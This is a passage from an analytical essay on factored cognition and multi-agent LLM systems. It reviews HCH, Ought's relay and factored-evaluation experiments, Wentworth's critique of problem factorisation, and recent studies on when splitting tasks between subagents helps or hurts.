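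Harth is writing about HCH, which has no training step. Distillation adds one, and it does create new primitives in his sense. When Christiano and colleagues trained a model on shuffles, a question that had required a series of smaller questions became one the model could answer in a single step. But the tree first had to work out the answers through those smaller questions, so distillation alone could not have produced Ramanujan's primitive from workers who could not solve his problems. Pretraining is much closer to the long experience Harth has in mind, and it gives every subagent a huge stock of primitives at the start.

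Shah thought Harth was too quick to rule out brute force. A tree in which everyone asks two sub-questions has about 2^100 workers after 100 levels, or roughly 10^30. With perfect distillation, about 100 rounds of training could approximate it. Shah saw no reason for so many workers to reason as one person would. They might test huge numbers of continued fractions and keep the one that fits, without a flash of insight. This works when somebody can recognise the right answer, as mathematicians often can, and it depends on each round of distillation losing very little.

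Harth was more hopeful about debate, a method in which AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge, because it too relies on recognising an answer. HCH has to find the right way to divide a problem, whereas a system in a debate can produce the answer by any means, as long as it can then explain the answer in steps the judge can verify. Ought first asked people to solve whole problems in pieces, then made a similar change in its experiments.

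### Ought's experiments with people

*Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes the simplest experiment. In it, 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of problems that need both mathematics and code. Each player had ten minutes on a puzzle, then left notes and code for the next. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The players started 40 puzzles and solved four.

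That is not as bad as it sounds, because the players spent about 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, which might not have been enough even for one person working alone. A progress update by Ought (2018) adds that some players could not have solved the puzzles under any conditions. Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare the relay with people working alone, and concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient.

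The individual cases are more informative. One chain reached 41 players, or nearly seven hours of work, and failed partly because of an error in a single line of code. Nobody found the error because each player had only ten minutes, which was too short to understand such a large program. This is a small example of Dai's credit assignment problem, and it occurred even though every player could read the code.

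One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. The same participant made good progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Someone had to understand the puzzle well enough to request that job, even though the participant could do it without understanding the puzzle.

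The relay was only a loose test of factored cognition, because every player could see the whole problem. In late 2018 Ought also ran seven one-hour sessions in which 7 to 10 people answered questions through a tree of workspaces. Most sessions used reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Each worker usually had 90 seconds per workspace. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes needed at least one to two hours from the group, so most went unfinished. Ought thought the participants could learn to solve them reliably with more time and practice. It described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and said the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem.

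All the participants could presumably have answered an SAT question if they had seen the passage. The delay therefore came from dividing the work, and is weak evidence about whether a tree can supply a skill that its workers lack.

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that interesting tasks needed extremely large trees, and that there was little point in using decomposition to do what experts or trained models could already do. Ought began to break down the task of checking answers instead. In one version, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review, and one was trying to deceive the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, each of which went to a new judge with the same problem on a smaller scale.

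These trees also grew large. In one, 22 people completed 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching an answer. Ought had hoped that players trying to win would discover good ways to divide questions, but most of the strategies they found were specific to the game. Staff found it hard to devise better ones and concluded that a few people would have to work on the problem full-time, preferably people who knew some probability and logic.

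The last experiment (Ought, 2020) produced the clearest numbers. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with quotations, either directly or through smaller claims, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument, and the system accepted a claim only if the judges found every step likely to be valid.

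| What the judges assessed | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Smaller claims with quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The full tree rarely accepted a false claim, which was Ought's priority, but it rejected more than half of the true ones. Even these results overstate the tree's performance, because Ought chose the scoring settings for each row after seeing the data. Under two other settings, the full tree's accuracy was 59% and 55%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step. The results don't establish that the extra layer of claims helped.

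Many errors occurred when the relevant evidence couldn't fit in a short quotation. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which seemed to fit. Anyone who read the whole review would have realised that the critic meant immature adults, since one of them had graduated from college. But the clues were scattered across perhaps 5,000 characters of text, and the opposing expert could quote only about 200 characters at a time. Like the earthquake in the alarm example, the rest of the review explained away the evidence the judge saw.

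Some true claims failed for a similar reason. A critic can make it clear over a whole paragraph that a film is good without saying so in any one sentence. A reader picks this up easily, but an expert who has to prove it with quotations faces the same difficulty as the specialists whom knowledge engineers interviewed.

Ought suggested larger trees and rebuttals in the expert's own words but had tested neither. In a comment on Evans's (2020) announcement, *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, Dai wrote that the experiments did "not seem very conclusive". By then Ought had ended this line of work, and it went on to build Elicit, a tool that at first helped people make forecasts.

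### Wentworth's bureaucracy

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thought anyone with office experience should have expected the experiments to fail as they did. In 2022 he published a rant against problem factorisation, warning that the rant was uncharitable and harsher than his considered view. He called HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy" and argued that most real bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, but their organisations still work badly because it is hard to divide a problem so that people can work on each part while knowing little about the others.

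Wentworth's earlier essay *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource* gives the economic version of this argument. Industries exist to help ordinary people deal with complicated systems. For example, a business owner who needs a contract knows what the business wants, and a lawyer knows the law. Wentworth expects an owner who also knows the law to write a better contract than the owner and lawyer would together. He says people have had centuries and plenty of financial incentives to solve this problem but have found no general solution. He accepts that production lines and competitive markets divide work well, but a tree that depends on dividing work at every step can fail because of one problem nobody knows how to divide.

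Wentworth relied partly on the account of a relay player, who said that the shared notes were mostly useless, people kept repeating work, and eventually somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in one turn. Wentworth says this basically matches the published results, but Goldhaber and Evans also describe a puzzle that three players solved by quickly building on one another's work. The relay is weak evidence because people who disagreed with Wentworth had also expected it to go badly. Before anyone played, Shah predicted that a puzzle that takes one person about five hours would take more than 250 hours by relay, or 1,500 turns.

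Shah replied that a tree of models differs from a company because the models share a goal and are identical. Since they are identical, he said, designers can develop an elaborate way of working together once and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to train each employee. Wentworth accepted the point about identical copies, but thought people should be testing it if the plan depended on it. He was less persuaded by the argument from scale, since bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

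Dai, himself a sceptic about HCH, also thought the comparison with offices was hasty, because economic theories of why organisations waste effort mostly assume that people have different interests, whereas copies of one person would share the same ones. Wentworth replied that in his experience of start-ups with about 20 people, coordination was difficult even though nearly everyone wanted the company to succeed. Another commenter described a shared house early in the pandemic. The residents were honest, trusted one another and had similar aims, but they spent hours each week negotiating rules because they lacked a good way to tell one another what things cost. This changed when they agreed to pay the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection they took.

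Wentworth also described a danger specific to very large trees. Suppose a worker near the bottom ignores the question and returns a compelling argument that the person at the top urgently needs to hear something else. If workers pass on whatever they find most persuasive, the most persuasive arguments in the tree will reach the top, whether or not they are true. This could happen even if every worker is honest.

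One commenter replied that most of these objections show only that HCH would be inefficient. With unlimited workers, HCH can devote 99% of its effort to checking. The person at the top could pass the question unchanged to something like a scientific community, in which many teams try different approaches and criticise one another's results, so the final answer could still be right even if most teams failed.

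Wentworth said it was a capability problem too. If you can't tell a real expert from an impressive fraud, you probably can't tell who could judge them for you either, and adding more layers of advisers doesn't change that. The tree also can't correct a question that fails to express what the person at the top wanted. The commenter answered that a careful team would ask about ambiguities at every step and could work out most of the necessary precautions as it went. Wentworth doubted that anyone watching the team could tell whether it had missed any.

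The efficiency reply is strongest for problems like Ramanujan's, where workers can recognise a right answer once they have it, so unlimited labour makes up for a missing intuition. It helps less with a skill like translation if nobody in the tree knows the second language, because the workers could produce every possible sentence and still not know which to choose. The reply also defends only HCH, the ideal with unlimited labour. A real system has to do the checking with limited labour and compete with models trained directly on the task, and even the commenter thought amplification was harder to defend than HCH for this reason.

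## When does splitting a task between subagents lose what the task needs?

Participants in Ought's reading sessions didn't finish most of the questions, although each of them could presumably have answered the questions alone. Whether splitting a task makes capable workers fail like this depends largely on how much each worker needs to know about what the others learned.

### Short answers

Harth proposed that you can recognise a good subproblem by its short answer, where the "answer" is everything about the subproblem that the rest of the problem needs. Suppose you want the best move in a chess position. If you ask a helper to think about the position for an hour, the result will be ideas about many moves, which nobody could summarise briefly. If you ask how good one bishop move is, the helper may reply that it is terrible, and you lose little by not knowing why.

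He compares this to a 900,000-line software project that divides into three equal parts. A team writing one part needs to know what the other parts will provide, but not how they work. If that is simple to describe, the team's job is only slightly harder than writing a separate 300,000-line program.

A commenter replied that long answers do no harm when they are easy to combine. For example, two workers might each compute a long string of ones and zeros, and someone could then compare the strings digit by digit. The commenter suggested judging a decomposition by the total effort of solving the problem that way. This seems better than Harth's criterion in principle, but it is hard to apply before the work is done. Harth's criterion has the same problem to some extent, since he admits that people often don't know how to divide a topic well until they have thought about it a lot.

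The length of an answer can also depend on when the worker gets the question. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) illustrates this with two tasks. In one, three agents each read a private sensor that is right about a machine's state 70% of the time. A single probability from each agent is enough. If the odds of a fault start at 1 to 1 and all three sensors indicate a fault, each reading multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, which gives about 12.7 to 1.

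In the other task, one agent knows an error code and another has a manual that gives a yes-or-no decision for each of 64 codes, with yes for half of them. If all the codes are equally likely, each agent alone would put the probability of yes at 50%, and combining their two reports gives 50% again. Without the code, the agent with the manual would have to send all 64 decisions to be sure of including the right one. If it receives the code first, it can answer in one word.

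### Leaving the meeting early

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, made a related objection in a discussion with Harth. He thinks that understanding consists of a huge number of small routines that activate when they detect something relevant. A programmer can rely on the imperfect rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac because other routines detect exceptions, such as a file path.

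Byrnes compares this to a team meeting where you sit quietly until a colleague suggests an idea you tried last week without success, and then you speak up. Under factored cognition, he says, you would present your report and leave before the idea came up. This made him "cautiously pessimistic" about the approach.

In the burglar alarm example, an orchestrator that knows earthquakes matter can ask about them. Byrnes describes cases where nobody knows there is anything to ask, and the worker who would have noticed has left.

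An orchestrator could call the worker back for missing details. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, analyse systems in which a coordinator receives short reports and can return to the original records with extra work. In their example, a service centre has twelve appointments but staff for only eleven, and an outside provider may be able to take one. The coordinator can finish the plan at once if a specialist names a provider who is free, but must open the record to find out who it is if the specialist reports only that somebody is free. However, the specialist can give the vaguer report in more situations. Ao and colleagues prove that choosing reports to finish as many plans as possible immediately can make the rest take arbitrarily more work than necessary.

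Their results also show that specialists may have to coordinate what they report. Suppose two providers must offer the same one of 100 time slots, numbered 00 to 99, and each specialist can report one digit of a provider's slot. If both report the tens digit and the digits match, ten slots remain possible, and the coordinator may need ten more checks to learn whether the providers agree. If one reports the tens digit and the other reports the units digit, only one slot could suit both, and the coordinator needs just two checks. All these reports are equally long and accurate. Neither specialist can tell which digit is more useful without knowing what the other will send, so someone has to design the two reports together.

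Calling workers back answers only part of Byrnes's objection, because someone must first notice that they are needed. The service centre's coordinator can see that the plan is one provider short, but in Byrnes's meeting the bad idea looks fine to everyone still in the room. An orchestrator could send every new idea to all the subagents and ask for objections, but each subagent would then have to follow most of the task, and isolating them would save much less.

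### Bridge edges

In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe which tasks divide cleanly by representing an agent's work as a diagram with a dot for each step. An arrow runs from one step to a later one if the later step would go noticeably worse without the earlier step's result. A bridge edge is an arrow whose removal would split the diagram into two unconnected pieces.

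Suppose an agent spends ten steps choosing a hotel and ten more planning a walk that starts there. If the walk depends only on the hotel's address, the arrow that carries the address is a bridge, and a fresh agent could plan the walk from the address alone. If the walk also depends on an arrival time that the agent looked up while choosing the hotel, two arrows connect the halves. Neither is a bridge, because removing one leaves the halves connected by the other.

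Even in a long, strictly sequential task, every arrow is a bridge if each step needs only the result of the step before. The tasks that are hard to split are tightly coupled ones, where later steps keep drawing on many earlier results.

Yuan and colleagues prove that cutting a task at its bridges never increases the total context the agents have to process, provided the whole diagram is known in advance. A real orchestrator has to guess where the bridges will be, so their method, SAIGE, starts a subagent when the current step seems to have only one later use and the link looks like a bridge. Subagents can also look up earlier results if they need them, which keeps some of the knowledge in Byrnes's meeting room.

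They compared SAIGE with a single agent and three generic decomposition methods, allowing up to four agents. These are the scores out of 100 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model:

| Benchmark | Type of task | One agent | Generic methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 76.7 | 67.5 to 71.5 | 75.5 |
| NL2Repo | Writing a whole code library | 48.7 | 41.0 to 47.4 | 49.2 |
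| Deep Research Bench II | Research reports | 51.5 | 48.4 to 54.4 | 55.2 |
| AgentIF-OneDay | Everyday tasks | 53.6 | 52.7 to 65.9 | 71.8 |

All three generic methods did worse than a single agent on both kinds of programming task. Two of the three did better than it on the research and everyday tasks. The pattern was similar with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, although SAIGE's gain on the everyday tasks fell from 18 points to 12.

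Splitting a task can stop the work if the split drops a dependency between parts. In one failure, the task was to build the video game Doom to run on a simulated MIPS processor, and the simulator's memory layout determined which build settings would work. The orchestrator omitted this dependency. One agent kept changing settings that were not the problem, while another kept rebuilding and testing the game. Neither could get out of the loop, because the agent choosing the settings didn't have the memory layout.

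Adding agents helped only up to a point. On the everyday tasks, SAIGE scored 62.5 with up to two agents, 71.8 with up to four and 64.0 with up to six. Those tasks had an average of 2.82 bridges, which would divide them into just under four parts. Letting the subagents create their own subagents lowered the four-agent score to 66.4, and a further level lowered it to 63.2. This is discouraging for the deep trees of delegation that HCH depends on, at least on tasks that a few agents can handle.

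The bridge-edge explanation fits these scores, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that splitting helped on some benchmarks and hurt on others. Yuan and colleagues looked for the difference in coupling after seeing the results, and their two detailed dependency diagrams come from one run each. Programming also differs from everyday tasks in many ways besides coupling. SAIGE retried failed subtasks with a record of what went wrong, which may account for some of its gain. On the everyday tasks it processed slightly less input than the single agent, so extra input doesn't explain the gain.

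### A ledger with two costs

Even a task with few clean divisions may be worth splitting if it is long enough to make a single agent unreliable. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) gives a simple model of this trade-off, in which an agent makes more mistakes as its context gets longer and each handoff to a fresh agent may lose information.

Their example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction at a time. The instructions take 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a summary for the next agent takes 300. They express risk as the negative logarithm of the probability of success, because these numbers can be added from step to step. When a risk is small, the number is almost the same as the probability of failure. With c tokens in its context, an agent's risk on one transaction is:

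g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005c

Each handoff adds another 0.02. Anchan and Sen chose these figures to be plausible and did not measure them.

A single agent's context grows from 1,400 tokens at the first transaction to 9,000 at the twentieth and 41,000 at the hundredth, which raises its chance of a mistake on a transaction from 0.9% to 4.6% and then to about 19%. A fresh agent working from a summary starts with 1,700 tokens and about a 1% chance of a mistake, but the handoff adds a risk of about 2%.

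For a ledger of 20 transactions, the risks add up like this:

| Arrangement | Risk from transactions | Risk from handoffs | Chance that everything is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.56 | 0 | 57% |
| Fresh agent every transaction | 0.2085 | 19 × 0.02 = 0.38 | 55.5% |
| Fresh agent every five transactions | 0.2825 | 3 × 0.02 = 0.06 | 71% |

To get the last column, add the two risks and raise e to minus the total. For one agent, that is e^(−0.56), or 0.57.

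Handing off after every transaction removes most of the risk from long contexts, but the handoffs add slightly more risk than this removes. Handing off every five transactions keeps most of the reduction and needs only three handoffs. With 100 transactions, a single agent almost never completes the task. Using a fresh agent for each transaction succeeds about 5% of the time, and using one for every five transactions succeeds about 16% of the time.

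For long tasks, the best number of steps per agent is roughly

√(2h / λk)

where h is the cost of a handoff, λ is the extra risk per token and k is the number of tokens that each step adds. In the ledger this is √(0.04/0.002), or about 4.5. Costly handoffs call for longer turns, and rapidly growing contexts call for shorter ones. If a long context did no harm at all, λ would be zero and one agent would be best for a ledger of any length.

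The model assigns the same penalty to every handoff. The bridge-edge account suggests that this is the model's weakest assumption, because the penalty should depend on where you split the task. The ledger task can be split naturally after each transaction, but splitting the Doom task between the memory layout and the build settings loses the one fact that matters.

### The ledger test

Anchan and Sen tested the model with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI language model with downloadable weights. They used 300 ledgers, 100 each with 20, 50 and 100 transactions. Some transactions depended on much earlier ones. For example, a "release" returned money that an earlier transaction had put on hold, but it included only the hold's identification number, so the agent had to find the amount.

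The single agent got 2.7% of transactions wrong when its context was below 2,000 tokens and 71% wrong above 36,000. To measure the cost of a handoff, the researchers had the model do the same five transactions twice, once with the full history and once from a note. They used both measurements to predict how often one agent and a chain of agents with five transactions each would succeed:

| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Chain, predicted | Chain, observed |
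|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

These rates leave out percentage fees, because once the balance is wrong, every later fee is wrong too. The chain also reached the exact final balance more often, 64% versus 49% of the time on the shortest ledgers and 10% versus 0% on the longest.

The model predicted that splitting would start to help at 10 transactions, but Anchan and Sen tested nothing shorter than 20. Their experiment therefore confirms that splitting can help but doesn't test the prediction that it hurts on short tasks. The estimate of how much a handoff hurts was also so uncertain that the true effect could have been zero. They chose their method of analysis after all the runs were complete, so the close match is less impressive than a match with a blind prediction would be.

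How much a long context hurts also varies a great deal. In an earlier trial, the researchers put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose before arithmetic problems. The same model's arithmetic got no worse, with an error rate that stayed between 3.5% and 6%. But it left out the required answer line 25.5% of the time with the longest text and never with the shortest. A stronger model may stay accurate over much longer contexts, which would make splitting worthwhile only for longer tasks.

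The contents of the notes are a more important limit on what the test shows about factored cognition. The researchers asked each departing agent to write down the balance, every open hold and the last twelve transactions. No transaction referred back more than twelve steps, so a complete note contained everything the next agent could need. Someone who understood the task had worked out what mattered and put it into the instructions, much as a knowledge engineer would have. The test therefore measures how much is lost in handoffs when someone has already done that work well.

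### Why one ideal agent can't lose

If a model could make perfect use of a long context, splitting would have no advantage in accuracy. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, base this claim on a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can see and M the messages that a team writes from C. Then

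I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Summarising the evidence can't add information about the answer. An agent with access to C could write the team's messages itself, then do whatever the last member of the team would have done with them. If it makes the best possible use of C, it must do at least as well.

Anchan and Sen describe a similar theorem by Ao and colleagues. It shows that a network of agents that receives no new information from outside can't beat an ideal central decision maker who has everything the agents have.

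Both theorems assume that agents use their context perfectly and that the team has no information the single agent lacks. A subagent that runs an experiment or finds a new document adds information that was not in C, although a single agent with the same tools could do so too. The assumption of perfect context use is more doubtful. Tran and Kiela relax it by letting the single agent see only a damaged version of C. A message written from the undamaged version may then contain more information than the single agent can recover, so their proof no longer favours the single agent.

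They also compared real systems on questions that require several facts in sequence, giving each system the same budget for reasoning. With 500 tokens, one agent averaged 39.0% correct across four models and two sets of questions. A chain of subagents averaged 37.6%, and subagents working on parallel subtasks averaged 34.2%. With 100 tokens the chain did better, but that was too few for any system to reason usefully. The differences are small, and the questions were short, so a single agent had little context to lose track of. Anchan and Sen report that the order reversed when Tran and Kiela corrupted the context heavily enough.

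### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most striking result in favour of splitting. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 (2^20 − 1) moves. Leading models of the time usually failed with more than about six disks when one agent had to list all the moves.

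Meyerson and colleagues used several separate calls to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, for each move. The prompt contained the strategy, the previous move and the position of every disk, and each call returned the next move and the new position. The system accepted an answer once it had three more votes than any other. It discarded replies that were too long or in the wrong format, since these tended to come from faulty reasoning. The system made every move correctly.

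Voting makes a huge difference over so many steps. If a single call is right with probability p and there is only one plausible wrong answer, the chance that the right answer wins by k votes is:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If p is 0.999, the chance of a million correct moves in a row without voting is essentially zero. With a required lead of three votes, the chance of a mistake on any one move is about one in a billion, and the whole sequence succeeds about 99.9% of the time. This calculation assumes that the calls make independent errors. In this experiment the errors were nearly independent: when the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 sample moves, no move went wrong both times. Copies of a model are much more likely to share errors on questions that require judgement.

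The theorems for a single agent don't contradict this result, because a real model's accuracy falls as its context grows. The puzzle also suits splitting unusually well. Each move depends only on the current position and the fixed strategy, so every link between one move and the next is a bridge. The agents pass on the entire position, so the handoff loses nothing. At this length, if each handoff had even a one in 100,000 chance of spoiling the run, the whole sequence would succeed only about 0.003% of the time.

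Meyerson and colleagues point out that the experiment tests whether models can carry out clear instructions, not whether they can work out what to do. The models were given both the steps and the strategy. The researchers also acknowledge that a short computer program can solve the puzzle. An expert system with the same strategy in its rules could presumably have solved it too. The result is good evidence that learned models can carry out an explicit method reliably, but it has little bearing on the escape argument, which concerns skills that nobody has made explicit.

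### Gains and losses by task

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with teams organised in four ways. It tested 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark, keeping the tools, prompts and computing budget the same. On financial analysis, a team with an orchestrator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent, in relative terms. On a planning game where each action limits the next, every type of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. On web browsing, a team whose members could talk to one another directly scored 9.2% higher.

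The gain in financial analysis fits the other evidence, including an expert-designed pipeline that beat automated ones on investors' transactions. Splitting the task hurt performance in the planning game but worked in the Towers of Hanoi, although both require a long sequence of moves. The strategy for the Towers of Hanoi was known in advance, and the position contained everything the next agent needed. Agents in the planning game had to make the plan themselves, and a fixed computing budget left each with less computation for doing so.

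Kim and colleagues also found that, in their data, adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent scored above about 45%. This isn't a general limit, since SAIGE improved on single agents that already scored 53.6 and 62.3 on the everyday tasks in Yuan and colleagues' study. Kim and colleagues' formula for predicting scores explains only about 37% of the variation in results it wasn't fitted to, though it correctly predicts the best arrangement in 87% of such cases.

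Kim and colleagues measured 17.2-fold error amplification when agents worked independently, compared with 4.4-fold when an orchestrator reviewed their results. So some of the loss from splitting a task comes from mistakes that nobody catches, and a better summary would not prevent that loss.

Splitting a task isn't always worthwhile, even when every result can be checked perfectly. *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) had models write short programs and prove them correct. One arrangement gave each agent the whole problem. The other split the proof into theorems, gave each to its own agent, and used Lean, a proof-checking program, to verify every result. A proved theorem stays true whatever the other agents find, so it has the semantic modularity that MYCIN's rules lacked.

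Three of the four leading models still did better with the whole problem. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.1% of the tasks that way and 66.7% with separate theorems. GPT-5 fell from 64.6% to 57.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 63.3% to 51.9%, while Gemini 3 Pro rose slightly, from 55.6% to 57.7%. The budgets were unequal, since the split system could use up to twice as many turns, but the agents with the whole problem had 16 independent attempts, any of which could succeed.

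One likely reason is that the theorems depend on how the program is written. To prove that a loop works, an agent needs a statement that stays true on every repetition. If that statement is too weak, the agent's theorem may be impossible to prove, and strengthening the statement changes the theorems that other agents are working on. The proofs are independent only once the theorems are fixed. An agent that has the whole problem can change the statement and the affected theorems together.

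Splitting may still help on larger programs. Gloeckle and colleagues saw the split system keep improving long proofs about sorting algorithms over hundreds of calls, though they call this evidence anecdotal.

### Is expert judgement tightly coupled?

None of these studies mapped how the parts of an expert's judgement depend on each other, so the answer must be inferred from cases that other researchers studied for different reasons. Those cases give mixed evidence on whether splitting a task loses what it needs.

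The task Goldberg's clinicians did looks easy to split between subagents. In the formulas that imitated their decisions, each test score's contribution doesn't depend on the other scores. A separate subagent could read each score and return one number, and the orchestrator would only have to add the numbers.

Other judgements look more like the programming tasks. In MYCIN's domain, leukaemia can explain away a rash, and in Ought's film review, the other paragraphs changed the meaning of "kids" and "brats". When many findings affect how to interpret one another, there may be no way to divide them that cuts only one dependency. A short answer about one finding then leaves out what it would have meant in combination with the rest.

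TasteVal suggests that a system can divide a task well even when the task includes a judgement whose parts depend on each other. Using separate agents to choose the experiments and write the code caused no measurable loss, probably because the agents had to exchange little more than a description of each experiment and its result. The choice of the next experiment could depend on all the earlier results, and the system left that choice to one agent.

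If this is typical, an orchestrator should delegate fact-gathering and testing but keep the weighing of evidence in one place. Hospitals do something similar when a physician sends a patient for a scan and receives a short report. But the physician can phone the radiologist if a later finding makes the scan look different, while an orchestrator can't go back to a subagent that has already reported and closed.

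Researchers could test the inference by applying Yuan and colleagues' definition to experts. They could remove one early finding at a time from the record of a difficult case and ask specialists to redo the later judgements. If removing a finding usually changed only the next judgement, the case would have natural places to divide. If it changed many judgements throughout the case, splitting the case would probably lose information the specialists were using.

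## Has the decomposition become the new hand-written part?

In June 2025 an employee of the Chinese company Moonshot AI was trying to get its Kimi model to collect stock-market information every day. The model had to check the news, look up past prices and analyse whatever met certain conditions. According to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, she had reached the 100th line of if-else code when she realised she was "hand-writing a multi-agent system".

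Her experience suggests an updated version of the argument from precedent. People no longer have to write rules about infections or soybeans, but they still have to decide what the subtasks are, what role each subagent has and which subagent works first. If they write all of this by hand in prompts and workflow code, knowledge engineering has only moved from the domain rules to the decomposition.

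### Hand-written rules for splitting

Some systems contain such rules quite literally. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *EFFGEN*, describe software that helps small language models act as agents. It gives each request a complexity score from 0 to 10 and splits the request into subtasks if the score reaches a threshold. The score is a weighted sum of five factors:

- the length of the request (15%)
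- the number of requirements, estimated by counting questions, conjunctions, numbered items and semicolons (25%)
- the number of subject areas its keywords suggest (20%)
- the number of kinds of tool it seems to need (20%)
- the depth of reasoning, judged from words such as "list", which scores 3, or "design", which scores 9 (20%)

Changing "list" to "design" therefore adds 0.2 × (9 − 3) = 1.2 points, whatever the task. The question "Which organism is most likely causing this patient's blood infection?" has ten words and one question mark, so its first two factors contribute only 0.15 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.8 points out of a possible 4, although MYCIN needed a whole knowledge base to answer it. The rules are crude, but Srivastava and colleagues report that this routing produced a gain of 3.6% with their smallest model and 7.9% with their largest.

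Other systems let a model choose the subtasks, but within hand-written limits. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) describes a research system that allows at most 16 subagents, requires a minimum number of reviews and withholds the tool for sending the final report until late in the process. These limits would be the same for a question about lasers as for one about tax. Nobody had to interview a specialist to write them, so they are closer to MYCIN's inference engine than to its medical rules.

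### Six automated designers and a majority vote

Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, tested six frameworks that try to design the decomposition automatically, so that people don't have to. ADAS and AFlow have a model write code for a workflow, test it and revise it. MAS-Zero designs a new team for each question. DyLAN starts with a team of agents in different roles and keeps the most useful ones. MaAS learns which operations to combine for a given question. MAS-Orchestra uses an orchestrator trained by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward.

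The alternative was very simple. One model answered each question five times, reasoning in writing, and the most common answer won. These are the scores with GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, and the total cost of each run:

| Benchmark | Majority vote | Best framework | Worst framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 87.4% ($46) | 87.0% ($39) | 82.3% ($38) |
| Advanced mathematics | 33.9% ($116) | 38.2% ($1,288) | 32.7% ($785) |
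| Fixing software bugs | 57.1% ($286) | 56.0% ($227) | 27.2% ($125) |
| Research in a large set of documents | 83.9% ($67) | 81.6% ($126) | 67.6% ($650) |

The vote beat all six frameworks on three of the four benchmarks, but five of them beat it on mathematics. MAS-Zero had the best score there but cost 11 times as much, while MAS-Orchestra scored 37.6% for $147. The comparison slightly favours the vote, because Jwalapuram and colleagues reported its best score from several sets of runs. A gap of less than a point therefore means little, but most of the frameworks lost by far more than that on software bugs.

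The workflows were often disappointing. Of the 14 final workflows AFlow produced, seven just ran one prompt three times and combined the answers, which is nearly the same as the majority vote. MAS-Orchestra's orchestrator could choose from four kinds of subagent but almost always used the same two. It also chose debates between agents more often for the science questions than for the much harder mathematics.

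DyLAN's roles had titles such as "Theoretical Physicist" and "Geometry Wizard". In one comparison, a team with expert roles scored 53.4% and a team of identical assistants scored 54.4%. This counts against the idea that roles are the new expert rules, because a job title contains hardly any expertise and the team without expert roles did no worse.

### The investor task

Ordinary benchmarks may not suit teams, so Jwalapuram and colleagues built one meant to suit them. Each of its 588 puzzles contains 30 days of share prices and the trades of two to six investors. In one version, every investor has sold shares before buying them, and the task is to find which investor could have reached a target profit earliest by buying those shares.

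In one example, George made $957 on completed trades that cost him $52,627. He also sold 64 Nvidia shares at $184.84 each, which he still has to buy. To make 1% overall, he must pay a price p per share such that:

957 + 64 × (184.84 − p) ≥ 0.01 × (52,627 + 64p)

He can therefore pay at most $189.67. The same calculation gives limits of $181.82 for Michael and $165.97 for Kevin. Nvidia first closed within George's limit on 29 December and within Michael's on 20 January, and it never closed within Kevin's, so George wins.

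No investor's calculation depends on another's, so the puzzle has obvious places to divide. The researchers designed a pipeline around them:

1. One agent reads the question and fills in a form with the investors' names, the profit target and whether the earliest or latest date wins. It does no arithmetic.
2. For each investor, a second agent finds the relevant trades and prices in the long prompt.
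3. A third agent sees only those excerpts and calculates the investor's profit so far and the price needed.
4. An ordinary Python program passes the information between agents, runs all the investors in parallel and picks the winner.

| Model | Majority vote | Researchers' pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.1% ($170) | 22.6% ($245) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% ($15) | 36.1% ($5) |
| GPT-5 | 57.0% ($478) | 96.5% ($555) |

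With GPT-5, the best automated framework scored only about six points higher than the vote and cost almost twice as much. MAS-Zero cost over $9,000 and scored 33.8%. The pipeline did not help GPT-4o because the model kept making mistakes in finding and calculating the numbers, so a good decomposition still needs competent workers.
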